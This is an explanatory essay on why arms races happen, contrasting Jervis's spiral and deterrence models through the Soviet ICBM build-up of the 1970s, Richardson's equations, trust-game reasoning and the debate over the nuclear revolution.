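# Misperception or the pursuit of advantage: what drives arms races, and what follows for arms control

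## What are the two explanations of an arms race?

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military capability with each other in mind. Scholars know the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union best, but they still disagree about what kept it going from the 1940s until the Soviet state dissolved in 1991. Some think that both governments mainly wanted to be safe, and that each mistook the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Others think that at least one of them wanted an advantage and built weapons to get it. The dispute matters for judging what treaties could have achieved, and it has returned in the debate over whether the United States and China could agree to limit artificial intelligence.

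Some writers reject the term "arms race". *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites the strategist Colin Gray, who supplied a widely used definition in 1971 but, looking back over 25 years of work in the field, concluded that nobody could define the term usefully or distinguish it from ordinary strategic rivalry. Costlow, Peters and Balzer advocate a larger American arsenal, and they mainly dispute the idea that each side builds simply in response to the other. Their objection doesn't rule out a loose definition, because rivals can watch each other closely while building mostly for other reasons.

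### The Soviet missiles of the 1970s

In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy a new generation of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based rockets that could reach the United States in about half an hour. Western analysts called the three types SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Most SS-17s carried four warheads, most SS-19s six and most SS-18s eight, later ten. Each warhead could go to its own target, an arrangement known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) estimates from Soviet documents that by 1978–79 almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads. The American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads.

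American analysts worried most about counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. The United States kept its ICBMs in roughly 1,000 underground silos. When every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each silo it hits, so the attack cannot improve the balance. MIRVs let one missile attack several silos. Podvig quotes a common assumption of the late 1970s that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force with as few as 210 of its 1,400 missiles. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could deliver two warheads to every silo, leaving nearly 1,200 missiles in reserve.

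In 1976 the director of the CIA had Team B, a panel of outside analysts led by the historian Richard Pipes, review the evidence. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), concluded that Moscow sought "clear superiority" and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. Team B rejected fear as the main motive. It argued that Russians thought they could be secure only at their neighbours' expense, and that growing strength would make them bolder. It said American intelligence had missed this through "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders had the motives Americans would have in their place. Lambeth (1975) had already judged, in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, that the Soviet Union was nearing the ability to carry out a disarming first strike on the Minuteman, the main American ICBM.

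Team B's complaint about earlier estimates had substance, although there are reasons to discount the team. The organisers deliberately picked people known for a sombre view of the Soviet threat and gave them at most twelve weeks, and the members admitted that the haste had left flaws. But in one earlier estimate, the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers. By October 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers against 1,054 American ones, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*.

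Podvig sees the same missiles as a response to fear. His main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. In the late 1960s Soviet soldiers, designers and politicians argued over whether to keep their existing missiles, which were so easy to destroy that they were useful mainly in a first strike, or to build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose to build the force that could survive. Hardened silos would protect more of the missiles, and putting several warheads on each missile would leave more warheads to retaliate with.

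The technical record fits this account fairly well. Hitting a silo takes accuracy, which is measured by the radius within which half the warheads land. American intelligence put that radius at 220 to 280 metres for the improved missiles that the Soviets began testing in 1977, but Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres, based on the flight tests. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the counterforce capability that American estimates had given it ten years earlier. Poor accuracy alone doesn't show what Soviet leaders wanted, because they may have wanted more than their engineers could deliver. Podvig's better evidence of their intentions is that they considered deploying a guided warhead, under development in the late 1970s, that would have improved accuracy a good deal, but did not deploy it. He does not go so far as to call the programme benign, and allows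 that Moscow wanted at least parity and perhaps some advantage.

Some of the facts fit both explanations. Team B took the hardening of Soviet command posts and communications as clear proof of an intent to fight a nuclear war, while Podvig takes much the same programme as proof of a plan to retaliate. A force that can survive an attack is useful for either purpose. Soviet commanders drew a conclusion similar to Team B's, but from weak protection. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they saw from satellite photographs that American silos stood close together under rather thin cover, and concluded that missiles so exposed must be first-strike weapons.

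### The spiral model and the deterrence model

*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) gives the standard account of how fear leads states to arm against each other. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so a government that feels exposed arms itself. The weapons that protect it usually also enable it to threaten its neighbours. The neighbours cannot be sure what the weapons are for, so they arm too, which gives the first government better grounds for its fear.

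The spiral model adds misperception as a cause. States that want only security arm against each other because each mistakes the other's fear for hostility and fails to see how its own conduct looks to the other. Each thinks its own weapons are obviously defensive, so when a rival arms in response, it concludes that the rival must have had bad intentions all along.

Jervis calls the opposing account the deterrence model. In this model the rival is an aggressor that reads restraint as weakness, and trouble comes when status quo states lack the strength or the credible threats to stop it. The two world wars are the usual illustrations of the two models. In the familiar account, threats and mobilisations in 1914 frightened the powers into a war that few of them wanted, while British concessions in the 1930s encouraged Hitler. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis adds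 that neither history closely fits the model it is supposed to illustrate.

### Error, uncertainty and ambition

The word "misperception" tends to cover two different conditions, and it is easy to lose sight of a third possibility behind it.

An error is a false belief about the rival, such as the American figures for Soviet accuracy. The 1963 estimate was also an error, but on the side of complacency rather than alarm. Better information can correct such errors, at least in principle.

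States can remain uncertain about each other's intentions even when neither has made a mistake. Jervis points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, so behaviour alone seldom reveals the motive. Even a government that is certain of its rival's good intentions today cannot rule out a different leadership in ten years. Because trusting the wrong state is dangerous, arming may be the sensible choice for both sides and still leave both worse off. Inspections might help, as might forces that are plainly of little use for attack, but clearer thinking will not solve the problem.

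An ambitious state knowingly prefers to be ahead. It would seek advantage even if it could trust the other side to keep to mutual restraint, whereas a security-seeker with that trust would accept restraint. Jervis suggests imagining that each government could have read the other's archives. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, this would have removed much of the conflict. If one side was seeking advantage, it would have changed little, and might have made things worse by showing that side how cautious its rival was.

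The distinction is less clear in practice, because a state may want superiority out of fear. Jervis thinks most of the civilian officials who sought superiority did so for self-protection, whether as insurance in case of war, to strengthen deterrence, or to quiet critics at home. For the purposes of an agreement, such a state still counts as an advantage-seeker, since it will not settle for equality. If each of two states feels safe only with the larger army, no treaty can satisfy both, however peaceful their aims. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma.

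The verdict also depends on how far back one traces the motive. According to the recent scholarship he describes, Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the West over Berlin, which sounds like ambition. But Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which are defensive aims.

### Causes at home

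Other explanations attribute arms races to military services, arms makers and elections within each country. Podvig's account is partly of this kind. He finds that the Soviet leadership approved three separate MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy the competing design bureaus and to hold down the cost of converting silos. He judges that the main cause of the whole buildup was the inertia of the military industry, which nobody in Moscow had the means to restrain. Costlow and colleagues cite interviews with former Soviet officials as evidence that the main cause was the wish of the Military Industrial Commission, which ran weapons procurement, to keep development and production steady. American analysts suspected some of this at the time. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* quotes a 1968 estimate that describes Soviet military policy as partly a product of Kremlin politics.

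American politics also influenced the arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. According to Jervis, some historians hold that Harry Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to win over the public after 1945, and that once voters were alarmed, any leader who tried to ease tensions expected to suffer politically.

Domestic causes are not quite on a par with the other two explanations. A missile built to keep a design bureau in work looks the same in a satellite photograph as one built to win a war, and the rival has to respond either way. A programme with purely internal origins can therefore start a spiral, or give an ambitious leader an advantage that nobody had planned.

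### Why the diagnosis matters

The two models imply opposite policies. Reassurance calms a rival that arms out of fear, and threats make it more dangerous. But reassurance encourages an ambitious rival, which only firmness can restrain. Either policy does harm if it misjudges the rival. The United States responded to the Soviet missiles of the 1970s with more accurate missiles of its own. If Team B was right, these were overdue. If Podvig is right, the United States was responding to a danger that did not exist, and its missiles created a real one for the Soviets, who after 1979 could count on fewer and fewer of their ICBMs surviving an attack.

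Nuclear weapons should have reduced the incentive for an arms race. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used in reply. When both sides have one, neither can escape destruction by striking first, a condition called mutual vulnerability or mutual assured destruction. A frightened state can then feel safe without matching every weapon its rival builds, and an ambitious one has little to gain from a few hundred more warheads. Many political scientists therefore expected the superpowers to compete less, but Jervis notes that the superpowers' leaders never found the theory convincing.

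The two models disagree about whether the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be hard to destroy. The spiral model implies that it should, because a government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. The deterrence model suggests the opposite. Threats are more credible when a state can carry them out without suffering unbearable harm, and Jervis observes that this is easier if it has counterforce weapons, which can destroy the other side's missiles before they are launched. The dispute lasted to the end of the Cold War. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how Soviet negotiators in the 1980s defended mutual vulnerability as a way to constrain Ronald Reagan's buildup.

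Arms control grew out of this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out its classic aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The Stimson Center summarises these as avoiding a war that neither side wants, limiting its scope and violence if it comes, and reducing the costs and risks of the competition. None of these aims requires disarmament. In a 1960 essay, now available as Schelling (2005), Schelling proposed "military collaboration with potential enemies", which could well mean helping both sides keep forces that survive an attack.

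The aims of arms control do not require a friendly rival. Jervis argues that even a highly aggressive state may share an interest in avoiding a war that starts because each side fears the other is about to strike. But as a state's ambitions grow, a bargain is possible on fewer subjects.

### Chronology, 1945–1991

- 1945: The United States builds the first atomic bombs and drops two on Japan.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
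- 1952–53: Both countries test thermonuclear devices.
- 1957: The Soviet Union tests an ICBM and launches Sputnik, the first satellite.
- 1962: The Cuban missile crisis. The United States is far ahead in nuclear weapons.
- Mid-1960s: The Soviet Union acquires a second-strike force, on Jervis's dating, and expands its ICBM force rapidly.
- 1970: The United States deploys the first MIRVed ICBM, the Minuteman III.
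- 1972: The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produce limits on missile launchers and on missile defences.
- 1974: The Soviet Union begins to deploy MIRVed ICBMs. Around this time the two arsenals reach rough parity.
- 1979: The two governments sign SALT II, which the US Senate never approves. Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December.
- 1983: Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences against missiles. Soviet negotiators walk out of talks on missiles in Europe.
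- 1985: Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader.
- 1987: The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolishes a whole class of land-based missiles.
- 1991: The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) cuts long-range forces. The Soviet Union dissolves in December.

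## How can states that want only security end up racing?

The idea that fear alone can turn peaceful states into rivals took its modern form soon after the Second World War. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in a 1950 article. A year later, in *History and Human Relations*, the historian Herbert Butterfield described the same predicament as "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler must live in dread of one another. Butterfield argued that each side feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the other's. Each side also knows that it means no harm, but the other cannot see into its mind and so can never be as sure.

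American scholars at first took little notice of Butterfield's and Herz's ideas. In the *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler recall a conference around the turn of the millennium at which one American admitted he had thought Jervis invented the security dilemma. Jervis had developed both men's ideas in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). According to Booth and Wheeler, his spiral model elaborates Butterfield's ideas, and his deterrence model builds on Herz's reservation that ambition rather than fear might explain the conduct of Nazi Germany.

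### How a peaceful state misreads its rival

In the spiral model, each government mistakes the other's arming for proof of hostility. It knows that its own missiles are for protection and assumes that its rival knows this too, so it rules out fear as the rival's reason for arming.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributes this to a failure of empathy. His example comes from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation that claimed the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical proverb that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest was evidence of Soviet guilt.

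A government that thinks this way will believe that the only drawback of buying more weapons is the price. It doesn't see that the extra weapons can leave it less safe, so when in doubt it will buy more, and it will put little effort into conciliation. But Jervis did not conclude that governments should presume a rival innocent. British leaders in the 1930s were very alert to the danger of provoking a frightened Germany, partly because of what they believed about 1914, and so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

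The mistaken belief that threats make others comply can also feed a spiral. Van Evera adds this cause in *Three Types of Spirals*, where he criticizes Jervis for never properly explaining what a spiral consists of. A government that holds this belief will punish a rival, meet more hostility, and conclude that the punishment was too mild. Van Evera attributes the belief to Kaiser Wilhelm II and to Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister. It needs a different remedy from the failure of empathy, because the government already knows that it is frightening the other side but misjudges how the other side will react.

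### Why some weapons alarm more than others

Psychology of this kind is always present, but arms races are not. Jervis's 1978 article explains much of the difference by two conditions.

Whether states that want only security end up racing depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. Relative cost matters most for arms races. Suppose a state can offset each dollar that its rival spends on attacking forces with fifty cents of defence. It can then answer a build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next build-up will be smaller again, and the competition dies away. When attack is cheaper, each build-up has to be larger than the last. A related question is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which matters more for crises than for races.

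The other condition is whether a state can protect itself with weapons that are of little use for attack. Forts come close, because they cannot move. Navies can usually be used for both. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same fleet could raid any coast and cut any rival off from its colonies, whatever Britain intended. Where states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, and everyone gets some warning when a state begins to buy offensive weapons.

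Together the two conditions give what Jervis calls four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy and have reason to strike first. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | A security dilemma, but a milder one, in which both sides may be able to feel safe. Nuclear version: both sides rely on well-protected single-warhead ICBMs and think limited nuclear war impossible. |
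| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors and get warning. Nuclear version: both sides rely on missile submarines, but submarines are easy to hunt down. | Doubly stable. Nuclear version: both sides rely on missile submarines that neither can find, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously. |

Jervis thinks that most of history belongs in the top right-hand box. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, the most dangerous box, but only because its governments expected short wars that the attacker would win. Trenches and machine guns actually gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that if governments had understood this, they would have been in the safest of the four boxes. The two conditions therefore matter largely through what governments believe about them, and a state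 that is right about its rival's motives can still race because it is wrong about weapons. Writing in 1978, he also warned that the superpowers could recreate the most dangerous conditions if both came to rely on MIRVed ICBMs.

The second condition is the weaker of the two. Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve would have been the best means of stopping it. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels. If peace depends on mutual vulnerability, a state threatens its rival by buying anything that would protect its own cities, such as missile defences or warheads accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground. Jervis accepts that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons has no clean definition, and claims only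 that people can often judge whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defence.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, had already put this process into mathematics. Let x be the first state's level of arms and y the second's. The speed at which each level changes is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

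dy/dt = lx − by + h

The constant k measures how strongly the first state reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constant g represents grievances that would lead the first state to arm even if its rival were unarmed. For the second state, the corresponding constants are l, b and h, respectively.

Two identical states stop adding arms when kx − ax + g = 0, where x is each side's arms. Each therefore settles at g/(a − k), provided k is smaller than a. If a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10, each settles at 20. If each state overestimates the other's arms by 60 percent, it reacts to 1.6 times the true figure, so k is effectively 0.8 and arms settle at 50. The 60 percent error raises arms by 150 percent because each state exaggerates arms that the other has already increased in response to its own exaggerated estimate. If each state doubles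 the true figure, k is effectively 1. Reaction then exactly cancels restraint, and arms grow without end because g remains.

One state's error is enough to leave both with more arms than they would otherwise have had. If the first state overestimates the second's arms by 60 percent and the second estimates the first's accurately, the first settles at 30 and the second at 25.

Jervis's first condition fits into Richardson's model, since a state that can answer a build-up with little spending has a low k. Jervis remarks that the model fits the years before 1914 well, when governments expected the attacker to win and military budgets responded sharply to each other. But a good fit is little evidence of motives, because a state that wants to dominate its neighbour can have as large a g as one with an honest complaint, and the curve looks the same. Richardson said his equations described what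 people would do if they did not stop to think.

### Racing without error

States that do stop to think can still race. Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts his companions therefore chases a rabbit himself, even though every hunter would most like a share of the stag.

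Suppose a state that wants only security values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, mutual racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If p is the chance it gives to its rival holding back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. A state that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, and correctly puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 percent, still does better to race.

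The threshold depends mostly on what happens to a state that gets cheated. If that outcome is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. At 1.5 it falls to one third. Jervis likewise thinks that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states which could survive a betrayal can wait and see what the other side does. American officials disagreed about whether they could survive falling behind when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought that the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The two sides could have reached these conclusions even if they had agreed about Soviet intentions.

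A state must also be confident that its rival trusts it. Suppose it sees an 80 percent chance that the rival is a security-seeker, and an 80 percent chance that such a rival would trust it enough to hold back. The chance that the rival holds back is then 64 percent, just under the threshold. Two peaceful governments that are fairly sure of each other's motives can therefore still race, because neither is sure enough that the other trusts it.

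Van Evera calls this kind of spiral a tragedy rather than a blunder. The state knows that its arms threaten its neighbour and will probably provoke a response, but it has no other way to be safe. Sometimes, though, governments wrongly believe they have no alternative. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the Persian–Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building without considering what would happen if neither did.

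### Learning the wrong lesson, and sending the right signal

The trust game shows how wary states start racing, but not why they should grow more hostile as the race continues. Jervis had written that states that can't read a rival's motives tend to assume the worst. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the American political scientist Charles Glaser objects that a rational state has no reason to think worse of a rival unless the rival's behaviour suggests it is more hostile than the state had believed.

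Andrew Kydd argued in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that a rival's arming makes a state more suspicious because the state does not know how frightened the rival is. Suppose you think it 70 percent likely that your rival is a security-seeker rather than an advantage-seeker. You expect an advantage-seeker to arm in any case, and a security-seeker to arm only if it is afraid of you, which you think 40 percent likely. Out of every 100 such rivals, 28 would arm as frightened security-seekers and 30 as advantage-seekers, so if your rival arms, you can correctly reason that the chance it is a security-seeker has dropped from 70 percent to about 48. Your confidence would have stayed at 70 percent if you had been certain that it was afraid, and fallen to zero if you had been certain that it was not. The latter certainty is the self-deception in Jervis's psychological account, which Kydd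 treated as an extreme case, as *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains. A spiral requires only that each side think the other might feel safe.

The same reasoning suggests how to rebuild trust. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd looked for signals that a security-seeker would be willing to send and an advantage-seeker would not. Mere promises fail because both kinds of state will make them. Wasting resources may also fail, since an advantage-seeker has even more to gain from being trusted and may be willing to waste more. The signal has to be a greater sacrifice for the advantage-seeker than for the security-seeker, such as giving up a chance to get ahead.

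The payoffs above can illustrate this. Suppose an advantage-seeker gets 5 instead of 3 for racing alone, with its other payoffs unchanged, and each state thinks there is an even chance that the other is a security-seeker. If everything depends on a single decision, both race, because one half is less than the two-thirds chance a security-seeker needs to hold back. Now suppose the decision is split into two steps. The first settles about 60 percent of what is at stake, and the states continue with restraint only if both held back. A security-seeker can expect 2.4 if it holds back in the first step and 2.3 if it races, so it holds back. An advantage-seeker can expect 2.9 if it races at once, but only 2.6 if it holds back first in order to exploit the second step. It therefore races at once, and the first step reveals which type each state is.

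With these numbers, if the first step covers less than half of the total, an advantage-seeker would still find it worthwhile to pretend, and if it covers more than two thirds, a security-seeker would find it too risky. Jervis, following Schelling, recommended breaking large bargains into a series of small ones so that neither side would lose much if the other cheated. Small steps do give that protection, but a step small enough to be perfectly safe may also be too small to prove that a state wants only security. Kydd's main historical example was the series of concessions that Gorbachev made in the late 1980s.

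### When a race makes sense

Jervis's two models do not cover every kind of rival. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, sorts states by whether they are greedy, meaning that they want to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether they are insecure. The spiral model is about insecure states without greed. The deterrence model is about greedy states that feel safe, and assumes they know that the state opposing them is peaceful. Neither model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure. Threats may restrain such a state's ambition but worsen its fear, while concessions may ease its fear but encourage its ambition. The categories also clarify what would refute the spiral model for a given war. For 1914, Glaser argues, one would have to show that something other than insecurity made Germany want the war, not just that Germany deliberately provoked it.

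He also describes a spiral in which nobody changes their mind. When one state builds threatening weapons, hardliners in the other may gain power over advocates of compromise, making the second state's policy more hostile.

In two later articles, *The Causes and Consequences of Arms Races* (2000) and *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser distinguished rational from suboptimal arming. A state arms rationally if a build-up is its best available policy, given its power, the balance between attack and defence, and what it can know about its rival. It arms suboptimally if it fails to choose a better available policy, perhaps because it misjudges the situation or because some group at home wants the weapons. Rational arming can be expensive and war may still follow, but the danger then comes from the state's circumstances, and holding back would have left it less safe. Only a suboptimal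 race itself causes avoidable harm. The many statistical studies that count how often arms races end in war therefore cannot show whether the racing was a mistake.

A state that arms can end up less safe than it was at the start, even if its rival only catches up. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* points out that Jervis's explanation covers only the loss of the state's temporary lead, which doesn't explain why the state would be worse off than before it armed. But the state has also spent money, and its rival may now think it greedier than before. And if attack has the advantage, two large forces facing each other may be more dangerous than two small ones.

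Scholars seldom agree about which arms races were suboptimal. Critics of the fleet that Admiral Tirpitz built for Germany before 1914 say that it rested on faulty analysis, and that it did little for German security because it gave Britain a reason to side against Germany. Glaser cites both this criticism and Scott Sagan's reply that German policy in those years had strong strategic reasons behind it. Whether a race was suboptimal depends on what the government could reasonably have concluded at the time, which historians have to reconstruct from incomplete records.

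### Can a peaceful state prove that it is peaceful?

The theory of costly signals can also be used to argue against the spiral model. If a peaceful state can send a signal that an ambitious one would not, two peaceful states should eventually recognise each other. Kydd himself drew this conclusion in a second 1997 article, *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, arguing that security-seekers reveal themselves by their ideology, by how they treat minorities at home and weak neighbours abroad, and by the forces they build. Democracies can do this especially well because outsiders can watch them make decisions. If he is right, a race that lasts for decades probably involves at least one state that wants more than security. Randall Schweller, another critic, holds that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state is present.

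Defenders of the spiral model reply that a peaceful state cannot always make a gesture that reveals its intentions. When attacking and defending forces look alike, it buys the same kinds of forces as an aggressor. Even when they look different, it may want some offensive weapons to help distant allies, retake lost ground, or deter an attack by threatening a counter-attack. An American force able to protect Western Europe was bound to look threatening to Moscow. The gesture may also be too dangerous. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions, with Austria, which had strong powers all around it and might not have survived the wait.

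Even perfect proof of a government's intentions would reveal little about those of its successor. This uncertainty alone cannot explain arms races, because it exists between every pair of states and many of them do not race. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more weapons, although neither could know who would govern the other in ten years.

The replies about weapons and danger are stronger, but they hold only in some conditions. They work well for Europe before 1914, when governments thought that a few weeks' delay could lose a war. A state with second-strike forces can still retaliate after being cheated, so it has less to lose by showing restraint, and a long race between two such states is harder to blame on fear alone. In 2001 Jervis came to doubt that the security dilemma had caused the Cold War, a conclusion that stunned Gavin, as he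 recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

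## Why would a nuclear state seek superiority?

By the late 1960s both superpowers had second-strike forces. Yet both kept building for another two decades, and the United States put much of its effort into weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles before launch. If states race because they fear a disarming attack, this race should have slowed.

According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, which Jervis, Glaser and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz developed, more weapons bring no advantage once both sides have secure second-strike forces. The theory rests on the claim that protecting missiles is easier and cheaper than finding and destroying them. If so, a state that falls behind can restore its ability to retaliate for less than its rival spends on threatening that ability. Crises should also become rarer, because the side defending the status quo usually cares more about the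 outcome and the challenger knows it.

Supporters of the theory knew that the superpowers had not behaved this way, and mostly blamed the armed services, weapons makers and Congress. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues instead that civilian leaders chose to compete because they thought it served American interests. He draws on declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. Green replied to two panels of scholars who reviewed the book, one assembled by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* and the other introduced by Mahnken in *Book Review Roundtable*.

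Green and Austin Long had argued in a 2015 article that second-strike forces were more vulnerable than scholars assumed. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press also argued, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), that nuclear competition is rational. Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject this line of thought in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a study for the Stimson Center. They point out that in 2006 Lieber and Press thought the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia, and warned that a frightened adversary might do something rash.

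### A delicate balance

Green's main claim is that mutual vulnerability can erode. A quieter submarine or a better guidance system may change how many weapons would survive an attack, so a state has to keep investing just to maintain its position. He calls the balance "delicate", a word he takes from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who warned in 1959 that a reliable ability to retaliate was harder to achieve than people thought.

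He also doubts that it is always clear who is defending the status quo, since both sides in Berlin could believe that they were. A government that wrongly thinks it could win a nuclear war may hold firm in a crisis, while one that correctly sees a stalemate backs down. American officials worried about this. In a 1975 estimate, US intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders probably expected their civil defences to preserve a core of political and economic officials through a nuclear war.

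Green argues that a state can benefit from competing even if it never escapes mutual vulnerability. A rival unsure whether it could retaliate in ten years may become more cautious now. It will also have to protect its missiles and submarines with money it could have spent on something more threatening. The state's allies may feel safer, and the rival may even moderate its diplomacy. If war came anyway, counterforce weapons might reduce the damage. Paul Nitze, who held senior posts under presidents of both parties, thought that attacking cities after deterrence had failed would be suicidal, and that only the ability to attack Soviet forces would persuade Moscow that it could not win.

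How a state competes depends on what it is good at. The United States led in technology, but its presidents had trouble persuading Congress to fund large forces. The Soviet government could extract resources from its economy more easily and produce weapons in large numbers. American presidents therefore had reason to improve the quality of their weapons while negotiating limits on the quantity, which is how Green explains Washington's interest in SALT.

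### What accuracy and MIRVs changed

Weapon quality mattered so much because it strongly affected how many of a rival's missiles would survive an attack. Suppose a state aims two warheads at each of its rival's 1,000 silos. If each warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the other, a silo has a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) of surviving both, and on average 250 missiles are left. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance, a silo has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving, and on average only 40 are left.

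| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left if each warhead has a 50% chance | Silos left if each warhead has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 250 | 40 |
| 3 | 125 | 8 |

A fairly modest gain in accuracy can make a warhead much more likely to destroy a silo. Suppose half the warheads land within a certain circle around the silo, and an explosion at the circle's edge is just close enough to destroy the silo. Each warhead then has a 50 percent chance of success. If misses follow the usual bell curve, shrinking the circle's radius by about a third raises that chance to 80 percent. The attacker would need about three and a half times the yield to get the same result from bigger explosions.

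Greater accuracy can also make up for having fewer warheads. An attacker with the less accurate warheads would need between four and five per silo to leave only 40 silos intact, so 2,000 accurate warheads can destroy as many silos as about 4,600 of the less accurate ones. A state that leads in accuracy can accept an equal limit on numbers and still have an advantage.

MIRVs made such an attack practical. To destroy 960 missiles, the attacker would need to use 2,000 of its own if each carried one warhead, but only 200 if each carried ten.

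But the attack reaches only the silos. Suppose the rival also has ten submarines at sea with 16 missiles each. Then 410 of its missiles survive an attack with the less accurate warheads, and 200 survive an attack with the more accurate ones. The gain in accuracy reduces the number of surviving silos by 84 percent, but the total number of surviving missiles by only about half. Missiles on trucks that keep moving have a similar effect. An attacker that wants to disarm its rival must therefore find the submarines and trucks as well, and must hope that the rival does not fire its silo-based missiles before the warheads arrive.

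### The American programmes

American officials made calculations of this kind. A 1972 National Security Council analysis found that improvements to the Minuteman could leave the Soviet Union with only 35 ICBMs after an American attack. A State Department assessment of November 1976 considered the MX, a larger and more accurate missile with ten warheads. It concluded that once the MX was in place, the Soviets could expect to lose nearly 90 percent of all their strategic warheads in an American first strike in the mid-1980s, which it called close to a disarming strike.

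Both figures need some care. The 1972 analysis left out missiles on submarines, and Green himself says that officials produced it to undermine a Pentagon plan that had leaked to Congress. The 1976 figure covered the whole Soviet force, but it assumed a missile that did not enter service until 1986, and then only in small numbers. Even a tenth of an arsenal of several thousand warheads is still several hundred.

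More surprisingly, Soviet missile submarines appear to have been vulnerable, although most analysts outside government had thought them almost impossible to find. A former senior intelligence official told Green and Long that in the 1970s "we could have taken out the entire deployed" Soviet fleet "on a signal". This is one anonymous source with a stake in the claim, but Glaser accepts the general finding, writing in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable for much of the period than the public literature had recognised.

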